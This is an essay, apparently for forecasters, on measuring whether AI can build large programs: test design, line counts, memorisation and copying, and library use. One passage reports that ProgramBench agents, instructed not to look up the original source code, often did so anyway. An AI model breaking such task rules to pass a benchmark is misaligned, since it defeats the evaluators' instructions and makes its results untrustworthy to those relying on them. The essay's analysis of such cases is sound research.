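Hidden tests help most if they differ in kind from the visible ones. In MirrorCode, even the visible tests run the whole program, so a model has less opportunity to build features that work only in isolation. But if no test combines two particular features, a perfect score doesn't show that they work together.

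### Why easily checked work goes best

Despite these problems, models have done far better on large programs than on many shorter jobs. The Redwood Research post on very large software tasks attributes this to how easily a model can check its own work. A model can write tests, run its program against them, and keep correcting it for days. It still makes poor decisions, but failed tests reveal many of them, and it can try again. This is the repair step that raised the 50-part program from 61% to 95%.

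Checkable work also helps during training, because an AI company can score millions of practice attempts automatically and train its models on the results. For work that only a person can judge, such as choosing a good research question, the company gets less training data and the model gets less feedback while it works.

A Redwood Research writer estimated that, as of March 2026, models could succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He assumed that a model could spend about as much as the person would cost. He put this task length at roughly 20 times what models manage on METR's more varied test suite. Even at the end of 2026, he expected models to reach a 90% success rate only on tasks that take a person hours or days. By these estimates, a forecasting question about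 whether AI *can* write a large program could resolve many years before one about whether it does so reliably.

In his own experiments, agents partly succeeded at writing two programs that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. He judged that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One program rivalled a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and lacked features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and had to remind the agents to keep going, because they tended to treat the work as finished too early. He doesn't name the programs, so others can't check his judgement.

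The first nine models tested on ProgramBench solved nothing, even though a model there can easily check its work by comparing its program with the original at any time. This result may still fit his explanation, because easy checking helps a model only if it keeps checking. Redwood Research found that a better *scaffold*, the program that runs an agent and gives it instructions, could make agents continue for much longer, whereas ProgramBench's developers deliberately used a minimal one. MirrorCode's failures are harder to explain this way, because the models had tests and plenty of tokens for ruff as well and still did not finish it.

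Success on these benchmarks is also weak evidence about software that lacks such a clear check, like the family tree that Jackson could judge only by looking at it.

### What the tests leave out

A program can pass every test and still be a poor basis for further work. On ProgramBench, models tended to put the whole program in a single file and to write longer functions than human programmers did. A user of the calendar wouldn't notice, but a programmer who wanted to add public holidays might have to read the whole file first. Redwood Research's writer also says the code from his two large projects was low in quality, although he has since found methods he thinks would have made most of it acceptable.

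Snorkel AI publishes results from a benchmark that makes a model build on code over several stages and tracks how code quality declines. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra at a high effort setting solved 69% of the checkpoints on the most lenient measure and 16% on the strictest. A model can therefore score well on core behaviour even when much else in the program is wrong.

Another way to judge a program is to have experienced programmers decide what they would accept. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores changes to existing open-source projects against lists of criteria for correctness and design. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, however good the rest is. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such tools. The tasks also start from existing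 programs, so readers can infer little about whole-program synthesis from the scores. But blocking criteria would suit a forecasting question about new programs, because they separate faults that make a program useless from faults that a user could tolerate.

The threshold's fourth clause requires only that the program work, so a calendar program that prints the right dates meets it even if its code is messy. A forecaster who cares about replacing software teams may want a stricter test. The tester could give the model a second specification, only after it has finished, that asks for a few new features in the same program. Messy code should make those features hard to add without breaking something, so the tester wouldn't need to judge style.

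Security is harder to test because the most important inputs are ones no ordinary user would type. A web service that shows students their timetables might pass a test that each student sees the right courses, yet still show anybody's timetable to a student who changes a number in the web address. A tester would find this fault only by trying to misuse the service. The Manifold author quoted earlier avoided this difficulty by not requiring the AI to be able to write highly secure code.

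When a model rebuilds an existing program, tests based on the original may require it to copy security flaws. If an email authentication library accepts a certain forged signature and a test records that result, a rebuilt library that rejects the forgery fails the test. A forecaster who wants the program to be secure would have to make security a separate requirement that overrides the original's behaviour, and pay somebody to attack the finished program.

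## What a line count measures

The forecasters who asked about programs of 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 lines chose a measure that is very easy to apply. A computer can count the lines in a repository in seconds, and the person running it doesn't have to understand the program. People counted lines of code before programs were stored in files. Programmers once entered code on punched cards, usually one line to a card, and according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, managers could count the cards.

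Lines of code are still the most common measure of software size, according to *Estimating Software Size*, guidance from the US government's audit office (GAO), and many organisations have line counts for their past programs. QSM, which sells software estimation tools, argues that no other measure better answers the question "How much code?"

Length also used to be good evidence of planning. A person can write a 50-line script without thinking much about its structure, but nobody can keep a whole 10,000-line program in mind, so its author has to divide it into parts and decide how they fit together. In 2016 a forecaster could reasonably assume that a machine would have to do the same.

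That assumption is weaker now, because models can write a lot of code at once. In *ProgramBench*'s tests, GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of a program in a single step. Models still plan, however. Ding and colleagues found that 11 of their 13 models typically did their longest stretch of reasoning within the first 12 steps, though attempts ran to dozens or hundreds of steps. For Claude Fable 5, that stretch averaged 52% of its total reasoning. But the same experiments show that a model that has planned carefully may still write a short program.

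### One program, three totals

The following program prints the number of days in a month (it ignores the 11 days missing from September 1752).

```python
# Print the number of days in a month.
# Usage: days.py year month

import sys

LENGTHS = [
    31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30,
    31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31,
]

def is_leap_year(year):
    # Up to 1752, every fourth year was a leap year.
    if year <= 1752:
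        return year % 4 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0 and (
        year % 100 != 0
        or year % 400 == 0
    )

year = int(sys.argv[1])
month = int(sys.argv[2])
days = LENGTHS[month - 1]
if month == 2 and is_leap_year(year):
    days = 29
print(days)
```

The file has 25 lines. Four are blank and three contain only a comment, which leaves 18 lines of code. Those 18 lines contain 12 *statements*, or separate instructions, because the list of month lengths and the second rule for leap years are single statements that each take up four lines. A programmer could put each statement on one line without changing what the program does.

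| What is counted | As written | With each statement on one line |
|---|---|---|
| Every line in the file | 25 | 19 |
| Lines that contain code | 18 | 12 |
| Statements | 12 | 12 |

In a large program with the same proportions, 10,000 total lines would include 7,200 lines of code and 4,800 statements. If a forecaster didn't say which of the three to count, more than half of the required size would be open to argument.

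Park (1992), in *Software Size Measurement*, counted a piece of Pascal code that took up 15 lines in one layout and 10 in another, but had 9 statements in both. Park warns that readers told only that a program has "163,000 source code instructions" can misjudge its size by a factor of three or more.

Park recommends that organisations start by counting lines rather than statements, even though statement counts don't depend on layout. Counting statements requires detailed rules for each language about where one statement ends and the next begins. In the Pascal example, he had to decide how to treat `then` and `else`. For lines, he suggests running the code through an automatic formatter first, so that everyone counts the same layout.

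A line count also depends on which files it includes. If the program above came with 20 lines of tests, including them would raise the total from 25 to 45. Models for estimating software costs have different rules for what to count, which Enser (2012) compares in *A Standard Process for Software Code Counting*. PRICE-S counts purchased code as well as code the project writes, while COCOMO leaves out purchased software and any test code that isn't delivered.

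Bundled libraries and generated files can make a much larger difference. *ProgramBench* lists the PHP interpreter at 1.97 million lines in its repository statistics, but at 278,000 in a chart that leaves out dependencies. For FFmpeg, the figures are 1.8 million and 486,000. The chart may leave out other files too, so libraries may not account for the whole gap. Two forecasters who agree to ask about "a program as large as PHP" could still have in mind sizes that differ by a factor of seven.

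The line count also depends on the programming language. CIO Wiki's *Source Lines of Code* gives an extreme example: a task that takes a few characters in APL, a very compact language, can take hundreds of lines in most assembly languages. A model allowed to choose its language therefore influences its line count. The original programs in ProgramBench are mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++, but models wrote their versions in Python in 36% of attempts. Python usually needs fewer lines than C.

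A question writer can prevent most of these disputes by naming a language, a formatter, the folders to include and a counting program, such as the Unified Code Counter, which Enser recommends. Two people who followed such rules separately should get about the same total, which is GAO's test of a reliable measure, but they couldn't tell from it whether the code had been hard to write.

### Long and easy, short and hard

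The driver for AMD's graphics cards, the largest in Linux, had 2.71 million lines of code in Linux 5.9, excluding comments and blank lines. Linux Adictos' *10% of the Linux kernel is already ... AMD territory* attributes about 1.79 million of them, or two thirds, to automatically generated files. These files mostly list names and numbers for the card's registers, the storage locations through which software controls the hardware. By 2026 the driver had grown to about 6.35 million lines, according to OSTechNix, which also describes the register files as mostly generated data.

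A short script can turn a hardware description into a million lines of this kind. The remaining 900,000 or so lines in version 5.9 had to make many different graphics cards work, which is much harder, but both kinds of line count equally toward the total. If a model wrote a modest driver and generated the register files with a script, it could pass a 50,000-line minimum because of the generated lines.

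Knowledge (XXG) describes the opposite case. In 1982, Bill Atkinson's managers at Apple began asking programmers to report each week how many lines they had written. That week Atkinson, who wrote the graphics software QuickDraw, had rewritten the code that handles irregular shapes, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter. He put "-2000" on the form. The rewrite took more skill than adding 2,000 lines would have, but it counted as negative output by the managers' measure.

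A forecasting question with a minimum length has the same fault as Atkinson's form. It also gives whoever runs the attempt a reason to ask for a longer program than the job needs. Copying the same code into several places raises the count, as CIO Wiki points out, and so does storing answers that the program could calculate. A calendar program that stored one line for every month from the year 1 to the year 9999 would have 119,988 lines of dates.

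Park's rules let a counter exclude dead code, which the program never uses. They wouldn't exclude the stored dates, because each is the right answer to a possible request. A judge could exclude all tables of data, but some programs need large ones, such as the dates on which each country has changed its clocks. Somebody would have to decide whether the program needed each table, so the line count would no longer be easy.

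### How much code models write

A minimum length might still work as a rough guide if models wrote programs about as long as people do. E2E-SWE and ProgramBench both allow the lengths to be compared, because each task comes from an existing project of known size.

In E2E-SWE, the models generally wrote far fewer lines than the original projects had, and the gap was widest for the largest projects. This may be partly because the tests cover only selected features. For each model, program length was not strongly related to passing the tests, and successes and failures occurred across the whole range of lengths. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs of similar size, but Sonnet 5 solved 43.1% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as Opus 4.6. Ding and colleagues conclude that line count reflects a model's coding style more than whether its code is correct.

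*ProgramBench* compares only the 207 solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests, so that very incomplete programs don't distort the result. Their median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 85% were shorter than the program they imitated. The exceptions were typically versions of small programs.

The models also organised their code differently. Their solutions had a median of 3 files, compared with 15 in the originals, and 60% had 3 or fewer. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a median of 39 functions where the originals had 133, and GPT-5.4 wrote 9 where the originals had 88. Claude Opus 4.7's functions averaged 29 lines, compared with 25 in the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions were the longest relative to the originals, at 42 lines compared with 26. A high line count may therefore not indicate careful structure, since a model could write 10,000 lines in one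 file with few divisions.

A minimum length is risky even when nobody pads the code. The typical solution in ProgramBench was 38% as long as the original. At that ratio, a model's version of a 10,000-line program would have about 3,800 lines and fail a 10,000-line minimum. The original would need about 26,000 lines for the model's version to pass. The median solution had 1,173 lines, fewer than the 2,000 that Zoellner required.

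The ratio is only a rough guide. A solution that failed a quarter of its tests may be short partly because it lacks features, and the choice of Python probably shortened some programs too. But E2E-SWE's successful programs passed every test, and they were no more likely than the failed ones to be long. A model can evidently meet a full set of requirements with much less code than the original authors used, at least when the requirements cover only the most important features.

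### Other ways to state the size

A question about rebuilding software can set a minimum for the *original* program and none for the model's version. Everyone then knows the size before the attempt starts, and the model can't change it by padding or by choosing a compact language. The original's size also says something about difficulty. *ProgramBench* gives each task a difficulty score based on its length and on how many outside libraries it needs to run:

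> score = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + libraries) − 2

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 10. A program with 8,000 lines and three libraries scores about 3.9 + 0.6 − 2, or 2.5. On programs that scored below 2, Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of 74% of the tests. It passed 52% on those between 2 and 4, and 25% on those that scored 4 or more. All nine models declined in the same order.

Because the score includes libraries, these results don't isolate the effect of length. The formula also uses logarithms, so doubling a program's length adds only 0.3 to its score. On this scale, 1,000 and 100,000 lines differ clearly, but 9,000 and 11,000 are nearly the same, even though a question with a 10,000-line minimum would accept only the longer program. Using the original program's size still requires counting rules, as the two figures for PHP show, and a new program has no original to measure.

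Estimated human working time avoids the arguments about layout and language, and it is closer to what a firm wants to know. But hardly anybody measures it. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree, the toolkit that Opus 4.7 rebuilt, runs from 2 to 17 weeks, so nobody could say whether gotree would meet a requirement of at least eight weeks of one person's work. *ProgramBench* is vaguer still. It suggests that an average task could take a person or a team days, weeks or months, but it includes no study of how long people need. Paying engineers to build the programs would settle the matter, but it would cost far more than the AI's attempt. The engineers would also have to work without AI, which may be increasingly unlike how they normally work.

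Cost estimators can also use *function points*, which measure what a program does for its users. The original method counts inputs, outputs, queries and stores of data, and weights them by complexity. The consortium COSMIC (2019) maintains a simpler version, which gives one point each time a group of data moves into the program, out of it, or to or from storage. For a calendar program, a request for one month would be worth about three points: one for the month and year the user types, one for the calendar, and one for the error message if the user asks for month 13.

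An estimator can count function points from the requirements before anyone writes code, and the count doesn't depend on the programming language or the layout of the code. But it leaves out most of the work between input and output. Calculating the weekday and skipping the missing days of 1752 add nothing to the calendar program's three points. A chess program that takes a position and prints a move could also score about three, however well it played. Function points suit office software that mostly stores and retrieves records, but they would badly understate the work in a compiler. A forecaster would also probably have to pay a trained person to count them.

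A list of required behaviours is easier to understand. Zoellner's list of features for a 2,000-line program was short, and a set of tests is a longer list. Padding the program doesn't raise the count, because extra code doesn't satisfy extra requirements. But, as with partial test scores, the total depends on how people divide up the behaviour. ProgramBench tried three ways of having an agent write tests. A single general prompt produced an average of 28 tests per program, and six specialised prompts produced 52. When the agent kept adding tests to reach more of the code, the median was 750, though the programs were no larger. A count of behaviours also misses how they affect one another, so a question writer should specify some combinations that must work, as SpecBench's hidden tests do.

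Compressing the source code before measuring it reduces the effect of repetition. A compression program replaces repeated text with short references to earlier copies, so thousands of similar lines add little. One programmer compressed a 16-megabyte register file from the AMD driver to 229 kilobytes, about a seventieth of its size. The calendar's 119,988 lines of dates would shrink in the same way, because there are only 14 possible calendars for an ordinary year. But anyone who knew that compressed size was being measured could pad a program with random numbers, which hardly compress. Atkinson's improvement would still count against him. Compressed size is also harder to interpret, because few programmers could say how much work 60 kilobytes of compressed code represents, though most have some idea of what 10,000 lines involves.

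GAO advises cost estimators to check a program's size with two different methods, and forecasters could do the same. Epoch AI, for instance, gives both gotree's length and its number of commands, which is more than 40. A question about rebuilding software could require the original to have at least 30 documented commands and at least 10,000 lines, counted with a named tool and excluding libraries and generated files. For a new program, the question writer would have to rely on a list of features and some combinations of them, and a judge would decide whether the list describes something large enough. Neither question needs a minimum length for the code that the AI writes.

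## Copied code, remembered code and libraries

An AI could deliver a program of any size by copying an existing one instead of writing it. The threshold's sixth clause rules this out. The simplest way to put the clause into a forecasting question is to ban verbatim copies, but that would cover only some of the ways a model can reuse someone else's program, because others don't produce identical text.

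Suppose the task is to write `cal`. The model could download the source code of an existing version and submit it, or reproduce that code from memory if it was in the training data. It could change the names and reorder the lines to make the copy look new. It could also translate a C version into Python, function by function, or write a few lines that call a calendar library to do all the work.

| What the model does | Does a ban on verbatim copies catch it? | Should a question exclude it? |
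|---|---|---|
| Fetches the source code | Yes | Yes |
| Reproduces the source code from training data | Yes, if somebody finds the original | Yes, except for passages that any programmer would write |
| Changes names and order | No | Yes |
| Translates the program into another language | No | Yes, because somebody else designed the program |
| Calls a library | No | Only if the library does the job that the specification describes |

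Changed names are easy to illustrate with the leap-year function from earlier. The version below gives the same answers with hardly any of the same text:

```python
def leap(y):
    if y > 1752:
        return y % 400 == 0 or (y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0)
    return y % 4 == 0
```

If a student disguised a whole calendar program like this, most teachers would call it plagiarism. But two programmers could easily have written these two functions independently, because the leap year rule leaves little choice. Similar code is better evidence of copying if it is long, or if it repeats choices the specification didn't force, such as an oddly worded error message.

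Translation is harder to judge. A firm with an old program in a language few people know would gladly pay for a translation, and programmers do such work openly. According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, the Python library chardet, which guesses how a text file encodes its characters, began in 2006 as a port of a Mozilla detector. But a translated program also fails the threshold's third clause, because the original programmers chose its structure.

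### Matching text

People usually look for copied code by searching for long sequences that two pieces of code share. A short minimum length produces thousands of harmless matches, but a long one lets a copier avoid detection with a few small changes.

GitHub (2021) searched suggestions from Copilot, its AI programming assistant, for code that matched the training data. Copilot had made 453,780 suggestions for Python code to nearly 300 employees who tried it in their daily work. Of these, 473 shared at least 60 consecutive "words" with the training data, where a word could be a name, a number or a punctuation mark. Sixty such words fill about six average lines of code.

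An engineer then read them. Removing near-duplicates left 185, and 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual ways of doing common tasks. He counted the remaining 41 as recitations, about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot for Python.

All 41 passages had appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 had appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot recited training data mainly at the start of a file, when it had little context. In one case it began an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared in the training data more than 700,000 times. GitHub (2023) later reported that matches made up less than 1% of suggestions and again found them mostly in empty or nearly empty files. By then Copilot could warn users of a match by comparing about 150 characters at a time with the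 public code on GitHub.

These figures are old and describe a tool that mostly added a few lines to somebody else's program. They are less reassuring about whole programs, because a model writing one starts with an empty folder, which is when Copilot recited training code most. Later models are also larger, and *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found that larger code models memorised more of their training data, though code models apparently memorised less than models trained on ordinary language.

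### Prompting a model to recite

A tester who suspects that a model has memorized a file can prompt it with the beginning of the file and check whether it continues the text correctly. Researchers commonly prompt with 50 tokens from the training data and check whether the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). This test requires the original file but not a search of all published code.

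An exact match is a strict standard. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal paper, points out that a continuation with one different token counts as a failure, although a reader would call it a copy. A model may also remember a passage that a particular prompt doesn't bring out. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. These figures are averages for particular models and datasets, and they vary so widely that they are little help in judging whether a model remembers one particular program.

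The test can also wrongly indicate that a model has memorized a text. If a tester types the first few month lengths, `31, 28, 31, 30`, any capable model will finish the list, whether or not it has seen the file they came from. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on comparable text that was not in the training data. If the model continues both equally well, its success shows only that the text was predictable. For `cal`, the tester could ask a programmer to write a new calendar program after the model's training had ended, then compare how well the model continues each program.

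### Remembered logic in new words

Even a well-designed test of this kind looks for matching text, so it would miss a model that remembered how a program works and wrote it differently. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues looked for such cases in four open models in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026). They had a version of each model from before it was trained on a certain collection of code. They picked functions from the collection that contained meaningful logic, such as a company's business rules, and gave both versions each function's signature and some of the code above it.

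A coding agent then ran the original function and the two completions on about ten inputs. Meeus and colleagues counted the logic as remembered if three things held: the later version's function agreed with the original on at least 80% of the inputs, its text was not a near-verbatim match, and the earlier version's function did not agree with the original. In one example, the original had fixed values for particular cities. The later version reproduced this logic in completely reorganised code and matched 80% of the results, while the earlier version matched none.

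Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met these conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. Meeus and colleagues also measured near-verbatim copying that appeared only in the later version, and found it in 0.3% to 1.0% of functions. The two methods mostly flagged different functions. For the largest model, comparing texts missed 92% of the functions that testing flagged, and 67% of the functions flagged by comparing texts failed to behave like the original.

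The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters and remembered 20% to 70% more than a smaller one from the same family. The leading models may therefore remember more, but nobody can repeat the experiment on them without access to earlier versions and the training data. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent memory may be better programming ability, because the later versions had also trained on other code.

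At a rate of 3.4%, a program with 300 functions would contain about ten remembered ones, far too few to call the program copied. But the rate is an average over many functions. In the Python sample, the training data contained an average of 83 functions that did much the same thing as a remembered function but were written differently, compared with 14 for an ordinary function. A calendar program probably has many such counterparts, while an internal tool that only one company uses may have none.

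Running each function takes two to five minutes, so Meeus and colleagues also tried asking a language model whether two functions do the same thing. The best judge found 68% of the matching functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. About 2% of the functions in that sample matched, so out of 10,000 the judge would flag about 134 correctly and 98 wrongly. The judge is good enough for choosing which functions to run, but too unreliable to settle a bet.

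### The chardet dispute

A disagreement over the chardet library in March 2026 showed that a similarity score may settle little. Mark Pilgrim had released chardet under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, wanted a more permissive licence and had Claude write a new version. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) calls version 7.0.0 a "ground-up" rewrite that other programs can use in place of the old version. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, found an average similarity of 0.04% between the new code and the old.

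Pilgrim objected that the rewrite was still a modification because its makers had had "ample exposure" to the original. In a traditional *clean-room* project, the people who write the new code have never seen the old code. According to LWN, Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a means to an end. He had started with an empty repository, without access to the old source code, and told Claude not to base anything on code under the old licence.

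In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard also admits that Claude already had knowledge of chardet, and he promises transcripts for "every time Claude touched the old codebase". Claude evidently had some contact with the old code, even though Blanchard had kept it out of the new repository. The new version has about 22 Python files, compared with 100 in the old one, and runs 41 times faster, which suggests that its design is largely new.

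Pilgrim's standard would work poorly for forecasts. If exposure alone makes a program a copy, almost nothing that a model trained on public code writes for a familiar purpose could count, and a question about such programs would resolve No however capable the model was. Accepting a score of 0.04% as proof of original work would be too lenient, because the model could still have remembered the logic. Whether the new licence is legal is a separate matter. A court could find a program too close to the original even if it took considerable skill to write, and a copied program could be legal because the code was free for anyone to use.

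### Memory in rebuilt programs

Memorisation is especially likely to affect benchmarks that ask a model to rebuild a well-known program, because the model has probably trained on the original. Epoch AI therefore screened MirrorCode's programs for memorisation. It reports that models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild programs that showed signs of memorisation. It concludes that memory did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them, and it expects the same ability to carry over to programs a model has never seen.

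Those two observations make it unlikely that models simply reproduced memorized programs, but they are weaker evidence about how much memorization helped. Famous programs tend to leave more traces in training data and may also be larger, so a model could have memorized much of one and still fail because of its size. Comparing programs of similar size and difficulty, some memorized and some not, would show the effect of memorization more clearly. A screen for memorized text could also fail to flag a program whose logic the model has learned well.

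Gotree was originally written in Go, but Claude Opus 4.7 also came within one test of rebuilding it in other languages, which it can't have done by reciting the Go files. MirrorCode's current leaderboard has models write most programs in both Go and Ada, a language with much less public code to learn from. Three of the 25 programs are private, which prevents AI companies from training on those tasks but not on the programs' source code, if that code is public.

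*ProgramBench* tested the effect of language directly by rerunning its nine models with a rule that the new program must be in a different language from the original. If the models had been relying on remembered code, they should have done worse. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did meaningfully worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other four models scored about the same as before.

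These results are hard to interpret because the rule changed which languages the models used as well as their opportunity to copy. In the original experiment, models had already picked a different language in half of their attempts. With the rule in place, the share of programs in Python rose from 36% to 51%. *ProgramBench* suggests that models don't reliably know which language suits them and that some did better because the rule pushed them towards one they handle well. The two Opus models may have done worse because it pushed them towards a language that suits them less, so their drop doesn't necessarily mean that they had been copying.

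A rule that the program must be written in a different language from the original blocks verbatim copying and is easy for a forecaster to check, but it can't prevent the translation of memorized code. To test whether the rule exposes copying, someone would have to also apply it to programs too new for the models to have seen. If switching languages lowered scores more for old programs than for new ones, memory would be the likely reason.

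### Looking up the original

Copying from memory leaves no record, but an agent that fetches code from the internet leaves a log of its commands, which a judge can check for copying. *ProgramBench* tried this with four models. The agents had internet access and instructions not to look for the original source code. Nine AI judges from three model families reviewed what each agent did, and an attempt was flagged if at least five found a violation.

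The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1% for the much weaker GPT-5 mini. In most flagged cases, the agent had looked up the program's source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models. Their agreement across all four models was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

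Many of the disagreements were about what copying means. In one case, an agent had read the source code of general-purpose libraries that the original program used, but not the program itself. Five judges called this a violation and four did not. In another, an agent had read public documentation for the published version of the program it was rebuilding. Four judges called this a violation and five did not. Reading a library's code to learn how to call it is ordinary work, but the same code may contain much of what the new program is supposed to do.

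The developers blocked internet access entirely, as Epoch AI does for MirrorCode. A forecasting question about real use can't easily do the same, because programmers and their agents routinely look things up. For instance, Zoellner's market on 2,000-line programs lets the AI browse the web, so even with his 30-day rule an agent could find sample code that somebody had published with the new model. A question that allows browsing should state which sources the agent may read and require the full log, so that a judge can check whether the agent kept to them.

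### Marcus's argument about regurgitation

Gary Marcus's broader objection applies even if no single file matches. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times* who had never written code, used AI tools to make LunchBox Buddy, an app that suggests lunches from a photo of the user's fridge. Marcus (2025), in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*, replied that such apps, libraries and tutorials already existed. He found a GitHub project, Deep-food, that he called "essentially identical in spirit", and assumed that the AI systems had trained on it or on similar code.

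He argues that a system can succeed on a familiar task through regurgitation, which is repeating what it has seen, or through generalisation, which is applying what it has seen to something new. Only generalisation would help with software that nobody has written before, and he thinks most of the skill in programming lies in writing such software. Roose's app could have come from either, so it is no evidence that AI could build an unfamiliar program.

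Research on benchmarks gives Marcus some support. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Models that had seen the problems were also more likely to succeed, because they knew details that the tests required but the task description left out. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* notes that models now solve nearly all of Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 public Python libraries to rebuild from a skeleton, and suggests this is probably because they were trained on those libraries.

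However, the existence of similar code doesn't show that a model used it. Marcus compared what the two fridge apps do, not their code, so his evidence fits a copied app and an independently written one equally well. Sharing an idea with an earlier program doesn't make a new program a regurgitation, or most human programmers would be regurgitating too. Companies regularly pay for new booking systems and online shops although thousands already exist.

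Marcus's next example also counts against the simplest version of his argument. A reporter from *The Guardian* asked seven people to build a clone of the 1980 game *Pac-Man* with AI tools, and it went badly. In *AI Coding Fantasy meets Pac-Man*, Marcus took this as proof that the tools were weak, and pointed out that the full source code of the Atari version was on GitHub. But if the tools worked by regurgitation, that code should have made the job easy. In a footnote, he notes that the Atari code is in assembly and guesses that the tools would handle that language poorly, which could explain why the code didn't help. If so, a model would need many examples of a program in a language it handles well before it could copy it, much as Copilot reproduced only passages that had appeared in at least ten files, and few large programs exist in that many versions.

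Rebuilds of large programs such as gotree, which has been rebuilt in several languages, are stronger evidence than anything Marcus could have considered in March 2025. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raised the more careful objection that MirrorCode's programs are mostly collections of standard functions, with many examples in the training data and little architecture to connect them. On this view, the model has seen nearly every part of the program before, though it doesn't remember the program itself.

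A model probably assembles many programs from familiar parts, and people work this way too. An experienced programmer who writes a calendar has seen leap-year functions, table layouts and date checks many times. Fitting 40 commands together so that they pass 2,000 tests still requires the planning and integration that the threshold is meant to measure. Reliance on familiar parts is a stronger objection to forecasts about original software, since a model might do much worse when it has no familiar parts to use.

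A forecaster can test for memorization by changing the task so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Memorize or Generalize* (2025) does this for short coding problems. A language model rewrites the known solution so that it does something different, then writes a new task description to fit. Another model checks the result. A system that relies on memory will tend to return the old solution.

The same method would work for a whole program. The specification could describe a calendar in which every fifth year is a leap year, weeks have eight days, and the country skipped 20 days in 1803. A model that reproduced `cal` from memory would fail, while one that understood calendars would have only slightly more to do than before. Changing three numbers would not be enough for a large program, since a model could reproduce the rest from memory and edit those lines. The changes would have to affect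 how the parts fit together, for example by letting each region of the country switch calendars on its own date, so that every function needed the region as an input.

### Programs made mostly of library calls

Marcus also excluded "gluing together" existing libraries from his programming task. Read strictly, this would rule out a great deal of ordinary software. These lines use BeautifulSoup, a Python library for reading web pages, to print every row of the tables on a page:

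```python
page = BeautifulSoup(text, "html.parser")
for row in page.find_all("tr"):
    print(row.get_text(" ", strip=True))
```

Suppose a model writes a program that relies on a library to parse web pages, and nearly all of the program's functionality comes from that library. If the specification asks for a program that lists public holidays from a government web page, a professional would also use the library, because writing a new parser would only add bugs. If the specification asks for a program that can parse web pages, the model has skipped the task. The code is the same in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by measuring only how much of the program consists of library calls.

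The same reasoning applies to graphics. In a *Pac-Man* clone, a large share of the lines might be calls to a graphics library to draw a wall, move a ghost or play a sound. But the program's own code has to determine where the walls are, how the ghosts chase the player and when the player loses a life. These features make the game *Pac-Man*, and the library contains none of them. If the model instead started with a ready-made maze game and replaced the pictures, it would have written very little of what the specification required.

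The human-written programs in *ProgramBench* need a median of ten outside libraries to run, and one needs 113. A ban on libraries would disqualify most of the programs that the models have to match. The GitHub engineer who sorted Copilot's suggestions did not count the standard way of using BeautifulSoup as a quotation, even though the same lines appeared in the training data. He compared it to saying that you are taking out the trash, which many people have said without quoting one another.

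People are stricter about pasted code, at least in principle. A programmer who uses a library names it in the program, the library's licence applies, and its developers can fix bugs in it later. Pasted code often has none of these advantages. According to research cited by GitHub, up to 11% of Java repositories may contain code resembling answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and most of that code appears without credit. It would be odd to forbid an AI to use libraries, which human programmers consider good practice, while overlooking short pasted passages because people paste code too.

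MirrorCode gives models no access to outside libraries, according to Epoch AI. This makes the results easier to interpret, because the model must write more of the program itself, but it also makes the task less like a programmer's job. A ban on outside libraries would not be enough to make a model write all of a calendar program itself, because Python includes a `calendar` module.

A better rule would allow any public library unless it already performs the main function in the specification, and the question writer would name the forbidden libraries in advance. To decide which to forbid, a programmer could write the shortest possible program around each likely library and run it on the hidden tests. If ten lines around Python's calendar module passed most of the tests for `cal`, the module would be forbidden. A similar program around BeautifulSoup would pass hardly any of them, so a model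 could use that library to add public holidays from a web page.

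## Training a network instead of writing a program

An AI asked for a calendar program could train a small network on a few thousand years labelled "leap" or "not leap" and deliver the network. Researchers call this *program induction*. The network learns to give the right outputs without anyone writing down the rule. In *program synthesis*, the AI writes code such as `year % 4 == 0`, which a computer can run without the AI.

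The AI is usually a network itself, whether it writes a program or trains another network. Codex was one, and so are the models behind current coding agents. The threshold's seventh clause concerns only what the AI delivers, so a model can meet it by writing 10,000 lines of Python but not by training a second network to replace those lines.

### One task done both ways

*RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato et al., 2017) compared the two approaches on a task from Microsoft Excel. A user gives a few examples of how to change some text, and the software fills in the rest of the column. If the user changes January to jan, February to feb and March to mar, the software should change April to apr.

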